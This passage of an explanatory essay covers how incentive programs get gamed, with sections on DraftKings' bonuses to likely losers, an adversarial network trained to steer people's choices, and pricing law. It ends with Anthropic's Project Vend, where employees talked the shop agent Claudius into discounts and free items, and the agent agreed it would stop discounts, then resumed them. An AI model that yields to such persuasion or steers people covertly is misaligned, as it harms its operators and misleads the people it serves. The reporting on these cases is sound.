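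The experiment also rewarded people for appearing to have a fixed characteristic, whereas an incentive-targeting system is meant to detect uplift. A retailer could use the same method to find out which signs of hesitation customers can easily produce, by paying random amounts for signs such as abandoned carts and long gaps between visits.

### Secrecy or transparency

Secrecy worked in Kenya, where the secret standard rule's error was only 3% higher than in weeks when nobody had a reason to manipulate. But participants had a week to work out each formula and only a few dollars to gain. Borrowers and shoppers have months, and they can read about what other people have discovered.

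It is also hard to make a rule secret again once some users know it, because it can spread to all of them. A company therefore can't safely test disclosure on a few people. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study suggests testing behaviors separately instead, by paying people to change many of them without revealing which ones the rule uses. The company can then calculate how much it would lose by disclosing the rule.

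The model used for such calculations is better at ranking rules than at predicting how badly each will do. With the final cost estimates, it predicted that disclosing the robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, very close to the result, but the researchers had revised those estimates after the experiment. In the 2020 version, the predicted increase was 4% and the actual increase was 8%. The final model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, when the actual error was $4.64.

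A company that prefers to keep its formula secret can still use a robust rule as insurance against a leak. The robust rule's error is about 8 cents higher than the standard rule's if nobody manipulates, but 51 cents lower if everyone learns the formula. On these figures, the robust rule has the lower expected error if the chance of a leak is greater than about 13%.

Secrecy harms users too, because people with an honest record can't find out why they were refused. European data-protection law gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy also rules out coupon lotteries and menus of deals, which work only if people know the terms.

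A payer may be able to publish the payment and still make gaming harder by keeping other information secret. *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) models a government that asks firms about their costs and then sets one public subsidy for research. A firm's benefit from the subsidy depends partly on its connections to other firms, so a firm that doesn't know those connections can't tell whether to overstate or understate its costs. This protection depends on the network, so it would not help a shop whose customers all know that looking hesitant brings a discount.

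### Raising the threshold

A system that pays everyone whose score passes a threshold can compensate for exaggeration by raising the threshold. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) works out how much to raise it.

In his model, the score is the estimated benefit of paying a person, and the payer wants to pay everyone for whom it is positive. People can change the records behind their score, but this does not change the real benefit of paying them. Moving the records a distance d costs a person λd²/2, and the payment is worth 1 to everybody. A person will therefore move up to √(2/λ). If each unit of movement raises the score by b, the most she is willing to add to it is

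ρ = b√(2/λ).

Bong calls ρ the manipulation buffer. If the payer announces a threshold k, everyone whose true score is at least k − ρ gets the money.

Suppose scores are in dollars and everyone's buffer is $0.90. If the payer announces a threshold of zero, it also pays people on whom it loses up to $0.90. If it announces a threshold of $0.90, the only people who can reach it are those with a true score of zero or more, who are the people the payer wanted to pay.

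This restores the ideal allocation, but deserving people have to game the system to benefit. Someone with a true score of $0.45 has to exaggerate it by another $0.45, which by Bong's formula uses up a quarter of what the payment is worth to her. If she is too honest to exaggerate, she gets nothing. Bong's measure of success includes the benefit of the payments but leaves out what people give up to qualify.

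A single correction no longer works when some people can exaggerate more than others. In Bong's example, one group has a buffer of 0.90 and another has a buffer of 0.35. The table adds made-up numbers to this example, with 1,000 people in each group and true scores spread evenly between −$1 and $1. A perfect rule would produce a total benefit of $500.

| Announced threshold | Lowest true score paid, buffer $0.90 | Lowest true score paid, buffer $0.35 | Benefit lost |
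|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$0.90 | −$0.35 | $233 |
| $0.35 | −$0.55 | $0 | $76 |
| $0.625 | −$0.275 | $0.275 | $38 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0.55 | $76 |

At $0.35, the payer treats the second group correctly but pays 275 people in the first group who should get nothing. At $0.90, it treats the first group correctly but fails to pay 275 people in the second group whom it should pay. At the midpoint, $0.625, it makes both mistakes, but they are smaller and cost half as much.

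The midpoint is best here because the groups are equally large and their scores are evenly spread. If 80% of people had the larger buffer, the best threshold would be $0.79. A payer that wants to avoid every harmful payment has to set the threshold at $0.90, and then the whole loss falls on people who are bad at gaming the system.

Separate thresholds of $0.90 and $0.35 would remove the loss entirely. But the payer would need to know each person's group, and people must not be able to fake their group as well. Bong notes that the law may forbid different thresholds for different groups. Applicants would probably also object to a higher threshold for people who are good with computers.

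Even an imperfect correction can prevent most of the damage. Bong simulated three groups with buffers of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, assuming that the payer knew the costs of manipulation but had to estimate the benefit of paying each person. With no correction, the payer lost about 45% of the possible benefit. The best single threshold for all three groups reduced the loss to 4%, and a separate threshold for each group reduced it to less than 1%.

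A payer that doesn't know the buffers can try to learn them by watching who manages to cross a published threshold and who fails. In another simulation, Bong compared setting each buffer at the middle of its estimated range with setting it at the top. Using the top reduced the harm from wrong payments by nine-tenths, but nearly doubled the benefit lost by leaving out people who should have been paid. The method works less well if people respond unpredictably or value the payment differently, because then no single buffer fits everyone in a group.

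### Letting people choose from a menu

A payer can sometimes avoid estimating people's types by offering a menu on which each type prefers the option meant for it. Economists call such a menu incentive-compatible. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2023) tested one in a program that paid Indian adults to walk.

An earlier program had paid people for walking 10,000 steps a day, and more than half of the money went to walking they would have done anyway. Setting a higher target for people who already walk a lot would waste less money. But if all targets pay the same, everybody has a reason to ask for the lowest one. The menu of targets therefore paid more for higher ones: 16 rupees a day for 10,000 steps, 18 for 12,000 and 20 for 14,000 (23 to 29 US cents).

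Suppose the effort of walking n thousand steps more than usual is equivalent to losing n²/2 rupees. The table shows what three people would gain from each option after subtracting that amount.

| Usual daily steps | 10,000 steps for 16 rupees | 12,000 steps for 18 rupees | 14,000 steps for 20 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | **11.5** | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 11,000 | 16.0 | **17.5** | 15.5 |
| 13,000 | 16.0 | 18.0 | **19.5** |

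Each person gains most by choosing a target somewhat above her usual number of steps, and nobody has to prove how much she usually walks. The extra 4 rupees for the highest target are worth the effort for someone who already walks almost that much, but far too little for someone who would have to double her steps. If all three targets paid 20 rupees, none of these people would gain by choosing a higher one.

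The experiment ran in the city of Coimbatore between 2019 and 2021. It involved 6,882 adults, many with diabetes or high blood pressure, on four-week contracts. J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India* lists the groups. The main comparison was between 970 people randomly assigned to the menu and 1,274 randomly assigned to a fixed target of 12,000 steps for 20 rupees. Another 207 got a pedometer but no payments. BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, gives the main results.

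| Group | Average daily steps | Average daily payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pedometer only | 7,192 | None |
| Fixed target of 12,000 | 7,720 | 5.9 rupees |
| Menu | 8,140 | 6.3 rupees |

The fixed target added 528 steps a day, about five minutes of brisk walking. The menu added another 420, which made the incentive 80% more effective. The small difference in payments could easily be due to chance. If the estimates are taken at face value, the menu reduced the payment for every 100 extra steps from about 1.1 rupees to 0.7. The 80% is less certain than the 420 steps, because it also depends on the small group that got only a pedometer.

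People chose targets much as the theory predicts. Among the fifth who had walked least before the program, 80% chose the lowest target, compared with 20% of the fifth who had walked most. Another 509 people chose from a menu on which every target paid the same. The more active people in this group tended to choose lower targets, and the group as a whole walked no more than people with the fixed target. The extra pay for higher targets was therefore essential, although Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that some people liked a demanding target for its own sake.

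The researchers also compared the menu with assigning each person a target. Targets based on age, sex and health measurements did worse than the menu, because these facts are poor predictors of how much a person walks. Targets based on how many steps people took before the program worked about as well as the menu, but someone who knew the rule could walk less while the researchers were counting, much as a household can raise its electricity baseline. Dizon-Ross and Zucker saw little of this, but they say it might become more common in a larger program.

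A menu does not stop all waste. A man who always walks 14,000 steps collects 20 rupees a day for doing nothing new. If the differences in pay between targets are too small, everyone picks the lowest target, and if they are too large, inactive people choose targets they fail to reach. Dizon-Ross and Zucker cite two other experiments in which offering a choice of incentives made results worse. In one, students chose between a simple payment for meditating and one that paid only for meditating three days in a row, and the choice may have been too complicated to make well.

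Such a menu is harder to build for coupons. Active walkers prefer the high target because it is easier for them to reach, but always-buyers and hesitant shoppers both prefer the larger discount. The shop has to attach the discount to something that always-buyers dislike more than hesitant shoppers do. For example, it could offer a lamp for $50 today or for $45 with delivery in two weeks. This separates the two types only if people who would pay full price are in more of a hurry.

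### Caps and delays

A cap limits how much one person can collect. In Kenya, no participant could earn more than 1,000 shillings from a week's challenge, no matter how many texts she sent. Stripe and Amazon cap the number of retention discounts per customer for a similar reason.

A cap limits the damage but often leaves gaming profitable. If a cyclist makes money each time she empties a bike station and fills it again, a limit of ten paid trips a day stops her only after the tenth. A cap removes the profit only when gaming has an upfront cost that takes several payments to recover. In the electricity example, a customer spent $2 to inflate her baseline and then gained $1 at each event. If the program paid her for at most two events before measuring the baseline again, she would only break even. But honest customers would then lose their rebates for the third event of a heat wave. A cap also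 works only if the payer can recognize the same person under two names.

A payer can make gaming harder by waiting before making an offer, because people then have to keep up a pretense for longer. A system that learns slowly has the same effect on someone who has to act like a different type of person on every trip. At a shop, however, a longer wait also gives hesitant customers more time to buy elsewhere.

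The payer can also make the offer immediately but delay payment, which leaves time to check for fraud. The delay may reduce motivation only slightly. In an earlier walking experiment with diabetics in India, Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that paying people more often did not make the incentives more effective. Those participants had joined a program run by researchers, so they may have trusted it to pay, whereas a stranger may not trust an online offer of $10 in three months.

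The same trial tested contracts that paid for a day's walking only if the person also met the target on enough other days. Aggarwal and colleagues found that these contracts worked better for more impatient people, so a demanding condition does not necessarily weaken an incentive. A similar condition would make fake accounts more expensive to run, because each would have to stay active for weeks. Someone who already walks every day would meet it easily.

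### Paying for later value

A company can base the payment on how much revenue a customer brings in. The payment app in the earlier fraud example could pay new users 20% of the first $50 it earns from them, instead of $10 for a first transaction. A real customer who brings in $50 over a year would still get $10. To collect the same $10, the operator of a fake account would have to generate $50 in revenue for the app, so the fraud would lose money even if false identities were free.

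If the new rule drives away the fake accounts and real people respond as before, the bonus turns from a $12,000 loss into an $8,000 profit. But some people who would join for $10 now will not join for $10 spread over a year. The 800 extra customers are each worth $40 after the bonus, so if the slower payment puts off 200 of them, the offer only breaks even.

This rule stops fake accounts but not always-buyers, who bring in real revenue and may be the people the app pays most reliably. The app still needs a holdout group to measure how much of the revenue its payments caused.

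### Keeping a permanent holdout group

A holdout group can also serve as a lottery, but its main use is to let the payer detect when a rule has stopped working, and it can be cheap. In the earlier example, 1,000 people a week leave their carts at a shop, including 300 persuadables and 100 always-buyers. Suppose the shop earns $20 on a full-price sale and sends $5 coupons. If it withholds the coupon from a random 10% of the 1,000, it loses 30 sales that would have earned $15 each after the discount and saves $5 on each of 10 sales to always-buyers, for a net cost of $400 a week.

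When another 1,000 always-buyers start leaving their carts, the shop withholds coupons from 200 people a week. It still loses $450 on persuadables, but it now saves $550 on 110 always-buyers. The holdout group therefore makes the shop $100 a week, because the average coupon has begun to lose money. Comparing one week's results from before the change with one week's from after it would be enough to show that uplift has fallen by half.

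The shop has to keep withholding the coupon from the comparison group after results show that the program works, when a manager is most tempted to give it to everyone. It also has to keep tracking people for months to catch fake accounts and to identify purchases that customers would have made later without a coupon.

### What each defense has to know

The defenses differ in how much the payer has to learn about the people it pays.

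| Defense | What the payer has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on easily faked behavior | How each behavior responds to money, and how much people differ | People find a cheaper way to fake it |
| Higher threshold | How far each group can raise its score | Deserving people who can't or won't exaggerate get nothing |
| Menu | Roughly how costs vary in the population | Some people still get paid for what they already do |
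| Cap | Which accounts belong to the same person | Gaming stays profitable up to the cap |
| Payment on later value | How much revenue each account brings in | Always-buyers collect too |
| Permanent holdout group | What a random group does without the incentive | It shows the damage but not who caused it |

A menu requires the least information about individuals, because its designers need only a general idea of how costs vary and each person's choice reveals the rest. Weights and thresholds depend on estimates of what it costs to fake a behavior, and those costs can fall as people learn. To account for this, Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups on the easiest ways to change each phone behavior, then discussed such tricks with every participant before measuring the costs. A company that measures the costs before its customers have learned these tricks will probably set its weights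 too high and its threshold too low.

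## Whether the payments serve the people who receive them

All of these defenses protect the payer. A company can use a holdout group to test whether its payments change behavior, but uplift measures only the size of that change, not whether it is good for the people paid. If payments for walking get an extra 10 people in 100 to walk, and free casino bets get an extra 10 in 100 to gamble, both have an uplift of 10 percentage points.

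An incentive-targeting system's calculation leaves out what the recipient gains from changing their behavior. Companies can reasonably answer that an offer adds an option without removing any, so an adult who accepts it presumably expects to benefit. For example, a shopper who buys a $50 lamp for $45 gets a lamp she wanted. This answer is weaker when people misjudge what accepting will lead to or find the behavior hard to stop. It also doesn't account for people who get no offer and may pay more because others get one.

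### Bonuses for gamblers who are expected to lose

In a casino game, the company's revenue is the customer's loss. On average,

loss = amount bet × house edge,

where the house edge is the share of each bet that the casino keeps. Suppose a $20 bonus leads a customer to bet an extra $2,000 on a slot game with a 5% edge. She can expect to lose $100, which is $80 more than the bonus was worth, and the casino gains that $80. A shop that spends $20 to make a sale also profits, but its customer goes home with something.

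Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the September 2026 New York Times report on the model that ranked DraftKings' casino customers by expected losses. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst at the company, told the Times that his job was to test the model on real customers. Each week the model used customers' recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", the economists' term for how strongly people respond to a change in price. Customers with below-average scores were due to get fewer incentives. Butts said the main question was whether a customer would give DraftKings more than DraftKings gave them.

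Two other former employees said they had warned that such targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that the company told them not to add protections. This claim is more serious than Butts's because it concerns what managers knew and chose, but it is also harder for an outsider to check.

DraftKings has responded that other companies use the same marketing tools. Its denial to Congress, which Tupikova reported, may not conflict with Butts's account. In a casino game, ranking customers by expected revenue gives the same order as ranking them by expected losses, so a company can build the first ranking without thinking of it as the second. The figures on losses and revenue that DraftKings withheld from Congress would help show what the bonuses did.

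Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, told the Times that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. That is a fair point about many of them, since someone who loses $30 on a Saturday night may have enjoyed it as much as a film. But a score based on expected losses cannot distinguish that person from someone losing their rent money. If people with a gambling problem respond more strongly to bonuses and then bet more, they will tend to get the highest scores, even if nobody at the company intended to target them.

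### The model that DraftKings did not adopt

A separate team at DraftKings built a model to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, told the Times that even simple rules could do better than guessing. He said the team was ready to present the model to Kalani and other officials in early 2025, but the meeting did not happen. Two former employees said the company had shelved two other attempts.

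The company does not dispute the outcome. Kalani said it had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because the technology was not evidence-based and the existing system was better. The company's chief executive, Jason Robins, had sounded more hopeful a year earlier, when he told Fortune (2024) that good models could help identify customers with a problem, though staff would still have to look into each case.

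A harm model, like a fraud detector, will flag many people by mistake. Suppose 3% of 100,000 customers have a serious problem, and the model flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 people correctly and 9,700 wrongly, so only 16% of the flagged customers have a problem. A flag would therefore be a poor reason to close an account, but it may be a good enough reason not to send a bonus, because a customer flagged by mistake loses only a promotion.

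A company could build this into the targeting itself by giving each customer the score

expected profit from the bonus − κ × probability of a serious problem,

where κ is the cost the company assigns to encouraging someone with a problem to gamble. If κ is $1,000 and the bonus would bring in $80, a flagged customer scores $80 − $160 = −$80 and gets nothing. An unflagged customer has about a 1.4% chance of a problem and scores $66, so the bonus goes out. Setting κ to zero gives back a ranking by profit alone. The size of κ is a moral judgment that no data can settle, but leaving it out amounts to choosing zero.

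DraftKings' objection to prediction is therefore hard to accept when the predictions would be used to withhold bonuses. By Butts's account, the company was willing to send bonuses based on uncertain predictions about who would respond, and withholding a bonus requires no more certainty than sending one.

### A reporter who imitated a problem gambler

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how the news organization ProPublica tested DraftKings' safeguards. Over ten weeks, Jake Pearson bet the way a compulsive gambler does and lost $10,000. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by making bigger and bigger bets to win back his losses, a classic sign of problem gambling. The next day, DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP program.

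Like a shopper who abandons a cart to see what the store will offer, Pearson deliberately followed a pattern of behavior to see what the company would offer him. The company rewarded him even though he showed warning signs of a gambling problem. He had lost thousands of dollars before it sent him its first message about responsible gambling, and it sent that message because the law required it, not because of how he was betting. It kept sending him promotions that encouraged him to bet after he had turned on tools meant to slow him down.

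One account cannot show why DraftKings sent the invitation. Pearson was betting a lot of money as well as losing it, and DraftKings might have invited a winner who bet as much. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of accounts that bet the same amounts on the same schedule, only one of which chases its losses. The episode also doesn't show that the casino model, or any machine learning, was involved.

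### What the lawsuits allege and what regulators have done

Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* describes a proposed class action in a Massachusetts federal court that accuses DraftKings of using AI to find vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then tempting them with promotions. Baltimore had made a similar accusation against DraftKings and its rival FanDuel in April 2025. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*, the city's complaint says the companies used predictive models, push notifications and VIP programs to exploit people, including some with signs of a gambling disorder. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

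Some commentary goes further than the evidence. Nishar (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in the present tense that the company is targeting likely losers, in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*. But the casino model in the Times report dates from 2023, and DraftKings denies such targeting. Nishar restates the foundation's view that governments should ban all advertising based on people's behavior. Such a ban would stop bonuses aimed at losing gamblers, but it could also stop a shop from sending a discount to someone who can't afford the full price.

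State regulators have responded more narrowly. Pearson (2026), in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*, reports that Louisiana's gambling board put off renewing the company's five-year license in October and gave it a four-month permit while investigators look into the stories. Ohio's regulators proposed limits on when betting apps can send ads to customers who have turned on responsible gambling tools. Their proposal would need no prediction, because those customers have identified themselves, but it wouldn't cover people who haven't turned on the tools.

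The Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and review how betting companies use AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Maine's regulator is monitoring the issue, but the state has no rule on AI in gambling, and its draft code for online casinos would not add one (Tupikova, 2026, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*).

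### A system that steered people against their interests

Gambling companies keep their results private, but laboratory experiments show how well a machine can learn to steer people with rewards. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes such a system, built in three steps.

1. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it made choices much as people do.
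2. They trained a second network, the adversary, to influence the first. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever raises a score.
3. They let the adversary hand out rewards to real people.

In one game, people chose between two options 100 times. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each option would give a reward if picked. Its goal was to make people pick one option, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the 100 rounds, so it could not simply assign more to the target. People still chose the target about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% if the adversary had treated the options equally.

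The adversary could do this because people saw only the reward for the option they chose. If someone has come to prefer the target and picks it nine times in ten, a reward attached to the other option has a 90% chance of going unseen. The adversary met its quota by assigning the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it, which made that option look worse than it was. An inspector who counted the assigned rewards would have found the same number for each option.

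A regulator checking a betting company might compare the total value of the bonuses it sends to two groups of customers and find no difference, even though the company times the bonuses so that one group bets far more.

In another game, the adversary learned to return money to people who had invested it. The person started each round with 20 units and could send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to give back. If the person sent all 20 units, the adversary received 60 and could return 30, so that each had 30, or keep all 60 and leave the person with nothing.

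Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible for itself and another to make the two players' earnings equal. Both did well. A selfish player in this game has a reason to be generous early, so that the other player keeps investing, and then to keep the money at the end. An early payment therefore isn't evidence that the payer is trying to benefit the recipient.

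### A system that helped groups keep a shared pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster et al., 2025) uses nearly the same method for a different purpose. In its game, a planner divides a common pool among several players. Each player keeps some of what she receives and returns the rest, which grows and refills the pool. Everybody does well if everybody returns enough, but each player earns more in the short run by keeping her share.

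The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner on these imitations to maximize the players' total earnings. When tested with real people, the planner produced a larger surplus than the simpler rules tested, and the players shared it more equally. The planner's payments were more generous when the pool was full. It gave less to players who kept too much, but only temporarily.

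A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose four players each receive 50 units from a pool of 200, and whatever they return grows by 40%. Three of them return 40 units each and the fourth returns nothing, so the new pool is 120 × 1.4 = 168 units. The table compares two ways of dividing the new pool, assuming the three again return 80% of their shares and the fourth again returns nothing.

| How the planner divides 168 units | Each of the three receives | The fourth receives | Next pool |
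|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 42 | 42 | 141 |
| Less to the fourth player | 54 | 6 | 181 |

The pool shrinks if it is divided equally but recovers if the fourth player gets a smaller share. Giving her nothing would save a few more units now, but she needs something to return before she can start cooperating.

Koster and colleagues then studied the trained planner and wrote a similar rule that they could explain. Players preferred this rule to the planner. Their preference is useful evidence about whether the system served them, because the planner's score measured only what players earned, and they may also care about understanding how they are treated.

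Both teams modeled human behavior, trained a machine to influence it and then tested the machine on people, but they scored their machines differently. The adversary in the choice game earned points when people picked an option the experimenters had selected, regardless of how that affected people's earnings, while the planner earned points only when the players did. The selfish and fair versions of the investment game show the same contrast within a single study.

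A planner can raise the group's total and still leave one member worse off. If it gave three players 20 more units each by taking 30 from the fourth, the total would rise by 30. The players in this experiment ended up more equal, but maximizing the total does not guarantee that.

The right score is also easier to choose in a game, where money is nearly all that the players have at stake and the experimenters can count it. A shop knows that a customer bought a lamp but not whether she was glad of it a month later. It could find out more by asking customers inside and outside its holdout group about their debts, savings or satisfaction. A gambling company could compare how many people with and without bonuses later asked it to bar them from betting. Such a trial would measure harm from the bonuses as directly as it measures revenue.

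### When a targeted discount helps buyers

The best argument for targeted discounts is that they let people buy things they otherwise could not afford. Whether the discounts do this depends on what the shop would charge if it had to charge everyone the same price.

Suppose two shops sell a coat that costs them $40. Some of their customers would pay up to $100, and the rest would pay up to $60. If each shop can identify the second group, it will set a list price of $100 and send that group a $40 coupon.

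| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who would pay $100 | 600 | 300 |
| Customers who would pay $60 | 400 | 700 |
| Most profitable single price | $100 | $60 |
| Coats sold at that price | 600 | 1,000 |
| Coats sold with targeted coupons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit at a single price | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit with targeted coupons | $44,000 | $32,000 |

At the first shop, the coupons let 400 more people buy coats, and nobody pays more than before. At the second, everyone could already buy a coat for $60. That shop sells no more coats with the coupons, and its extra $12,000 comes entirely from 300 people who now pay $100. An outsider who saw only the list price and the coupons could not tell the two shops apart.

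Varian (1985), in *Price Discrimination and Social Welfare*, showed that charging groups different prices can raise the combined gain of buyers and sellers only if it raises total sales. But buyers don't necessarily share in that gain. In the first shop, people who value a coat at $60 pay exactly $60, so the shop gets the whole benefit. A $45 coupon would leave each of them $5 better off. People therefore gain less as a system gets better at finding the smallest discount that will persuade them.

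In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used randomly assigned prices in a field experiment at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site, to estimate what each business would pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profit by 19% over the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained. Dubé and Misra note that this conclusion could change if one gives extra weight to customers who have less to begin with.

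That argument works best if the people who get discounts are also the people who need them, which targeting by uplift does not ensure. Someone with diabetes will buy test strips at almost any price she can manage. A discount would barely change her behavior, so the system is unlikely to offer her one. A well-off shopper with time to compare six websites could easily buy elsewhere, so he may get 20% off.

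A public subsidy can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a city offers $300 toward a $1,500 electric bike and pays only the people whose decision the money is likely to change. Many of them will be in households that can almost afford the bike. A poorer household that can't find the other $1,200 has an uplift of zero. The city would need a larger payment to help it, and would probably get fewer bikes for its money. If the city maximizes uplift per dollar, it chooses more bikes over helping poorer households without anyone having to discuss that choice.

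Targeting by need has a drawback, because the payer has to check who qualifies. But officials can verify whether someone is a student or on benefits, and a customer who doesn't get the discount can learn why. A customer who doesn't get a coupon based on browsing has no such explanation. These coupons may also encourage people to act poorer than they are, as the Chinese travelers who complained about fares suggest.

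### Rules on personalized prices in the United States

On August 19, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing. Its main demand concerns prices that consumers reasonably expect not to depend on their personal data. A business that personalizes such a price should clearly disclose that it does so, what the price is based on and which types of data it used (Tsoury, *The rules behind the retention offer*, 2026). The commission considers failing to disclose this likely to be unfair or deceptive.

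The federal proposal goes further than New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025, which requires a notice that an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set the price. A company would also have to give the reason for the price. It could say that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases, as long as this was accurate and complete. Telling the customer only that the price was "specially selected" would probably be misleading.

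How far this applies to coupons depends on what people expect. A shop could argue that its coupons need no notice, because shoppers who assume that everyone sees the same shelf price may still know that coupons differ. But the people with most reason to object are those who never receive a coupon. At the second coat shop, they pay $100 and would not see a notice printed on the coupon, which reaches only the customers who pay $60.

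A customer who read even a complete notice would learn which behavior to change, but not whether she pays more or less than other people. In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosing the exact formula made payments less accurate, and a general notice that prices depend on past purchases might have a similar but smaller effect. That loss of accuracy may be a good reason for a company to stop using personal data to charge loyal customers more, but it is a drawback for a lender or a public program that tries to find people in need.

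Disclosure is also a weak remedy for gambling bonuses. Someone who struggles to stop betting may still take a free bet even if she is told that an algorithm chose her for it. Ohio's proposal to limit the ads addresses that problem more directly.

### China's ban and the move to coupons

China has gone beyond disclosure by restricting the pricing itself. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 prohibited companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. The January 2026 ban on profile-based pricing is stricter, but platforms may respond by showing everyone the same price and varying their coupons.

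A hotel app that used to charge new customers 400 yuan a night and regular customers 500 can show both groups a price of 500 and send the new customers a coupon for 100, so everyone pays what they paid before. To prevent this, a regulator has to compare what people pay after discounts. That requires access to the platform's records, since a customer's screenshot shows only her own coupon.

A regulator that did so would still have to decide which differences to allow. Chinese antitrust guidelines from 2021 accept temporary offers to new users as a legitimate reason for dominant platforms to treat customers differently. Such offers can help a small company win customers from a large one. But if "new" includes anyone who has not ordered for a month, the exception allows much of the targeting that a platform would do with an uplift model anyway.

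Banning all personal coupons would close the gap, but the harm to customers would depend on the shop. In the coat example, a ban would save 300 people $40 each at the second shop and leave 400 people without a coat at the first. To tell which kind of shop it is dealing with, a regulator could require the shop to charge a random group of customers, or a few towns, its best single price for a while. If that price turned out well below the list price, the coupons had been hiding a price rise.

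## Language-model agents with money to spend

Coupon systems and bike-share rewards respond to actions, such as abandoning an online shopping cart or returning a bike to an empty station. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also responds to what people write. When a company connects one to tools for setting prices and placing orders, it becomes an agent, software that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. People can ask such an agent for a discount, and may get one by making an argument, telling a sob story or claiming to be the boss.

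A refusal doesn't stop anyone from asking again. If a request succeeds with probability p, brings a gain of G and costs c in effort, it is worth making whenever

p × G > c.

If the prize is a $70 sweatshirt and writing a message takes one minute of time worth $20 an hour, a request is worth making when it has at least about a 0.5% chance of success. Someone who made 140 requests, each with an independent 1% chance, would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real requests aren't independent, since an agent may remember earlier ones, but people also learn from each refusal what to try next.

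### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, a startup that tests the safety of AI agents. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit.

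Nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much less firm about money. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, which others then used to lower the prices they had been quoted. Some people got items free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal novelty that had become popular in the office.

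Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. An employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, so the discount amounted to a price cut for nearly everyone. If a snack cost the shop $2 and normally sold for $3, the discount would reduce the profit on each from $1 to 25 cents, and the shop would have to sell four times as many to earn the same amount. Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

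Discounts caused only part of the shop's losses. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar pattern across the company's agents, which regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in to help. This pattern fits Anthropic's explanation, but a direct test would compare how models with and without that training respond to the same requests.

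### Better tools and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, describes a much more successful shop. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could see what the shop had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering goods. A person still had to check each purchase, because Claudius had no way to pay suppliers. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes.

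Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Whether the shop gave away less overall depends on how common each was. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to made-up starting numbers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts worth $2 each | 100 | 20 |
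| Free items worth $10 each | 10 | 5 |
| Refunds of $10 each | 10 | 30 |
| Store credits of $10 each | 10 | 20 |
| Total given away | $500 | $590 |

In this example, a manager who watched only the discounts would see a great improvement while the shop's generosity cost it 18% more.

Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots. An argument that persuades one agent therefore has a good chance of persuading the other.

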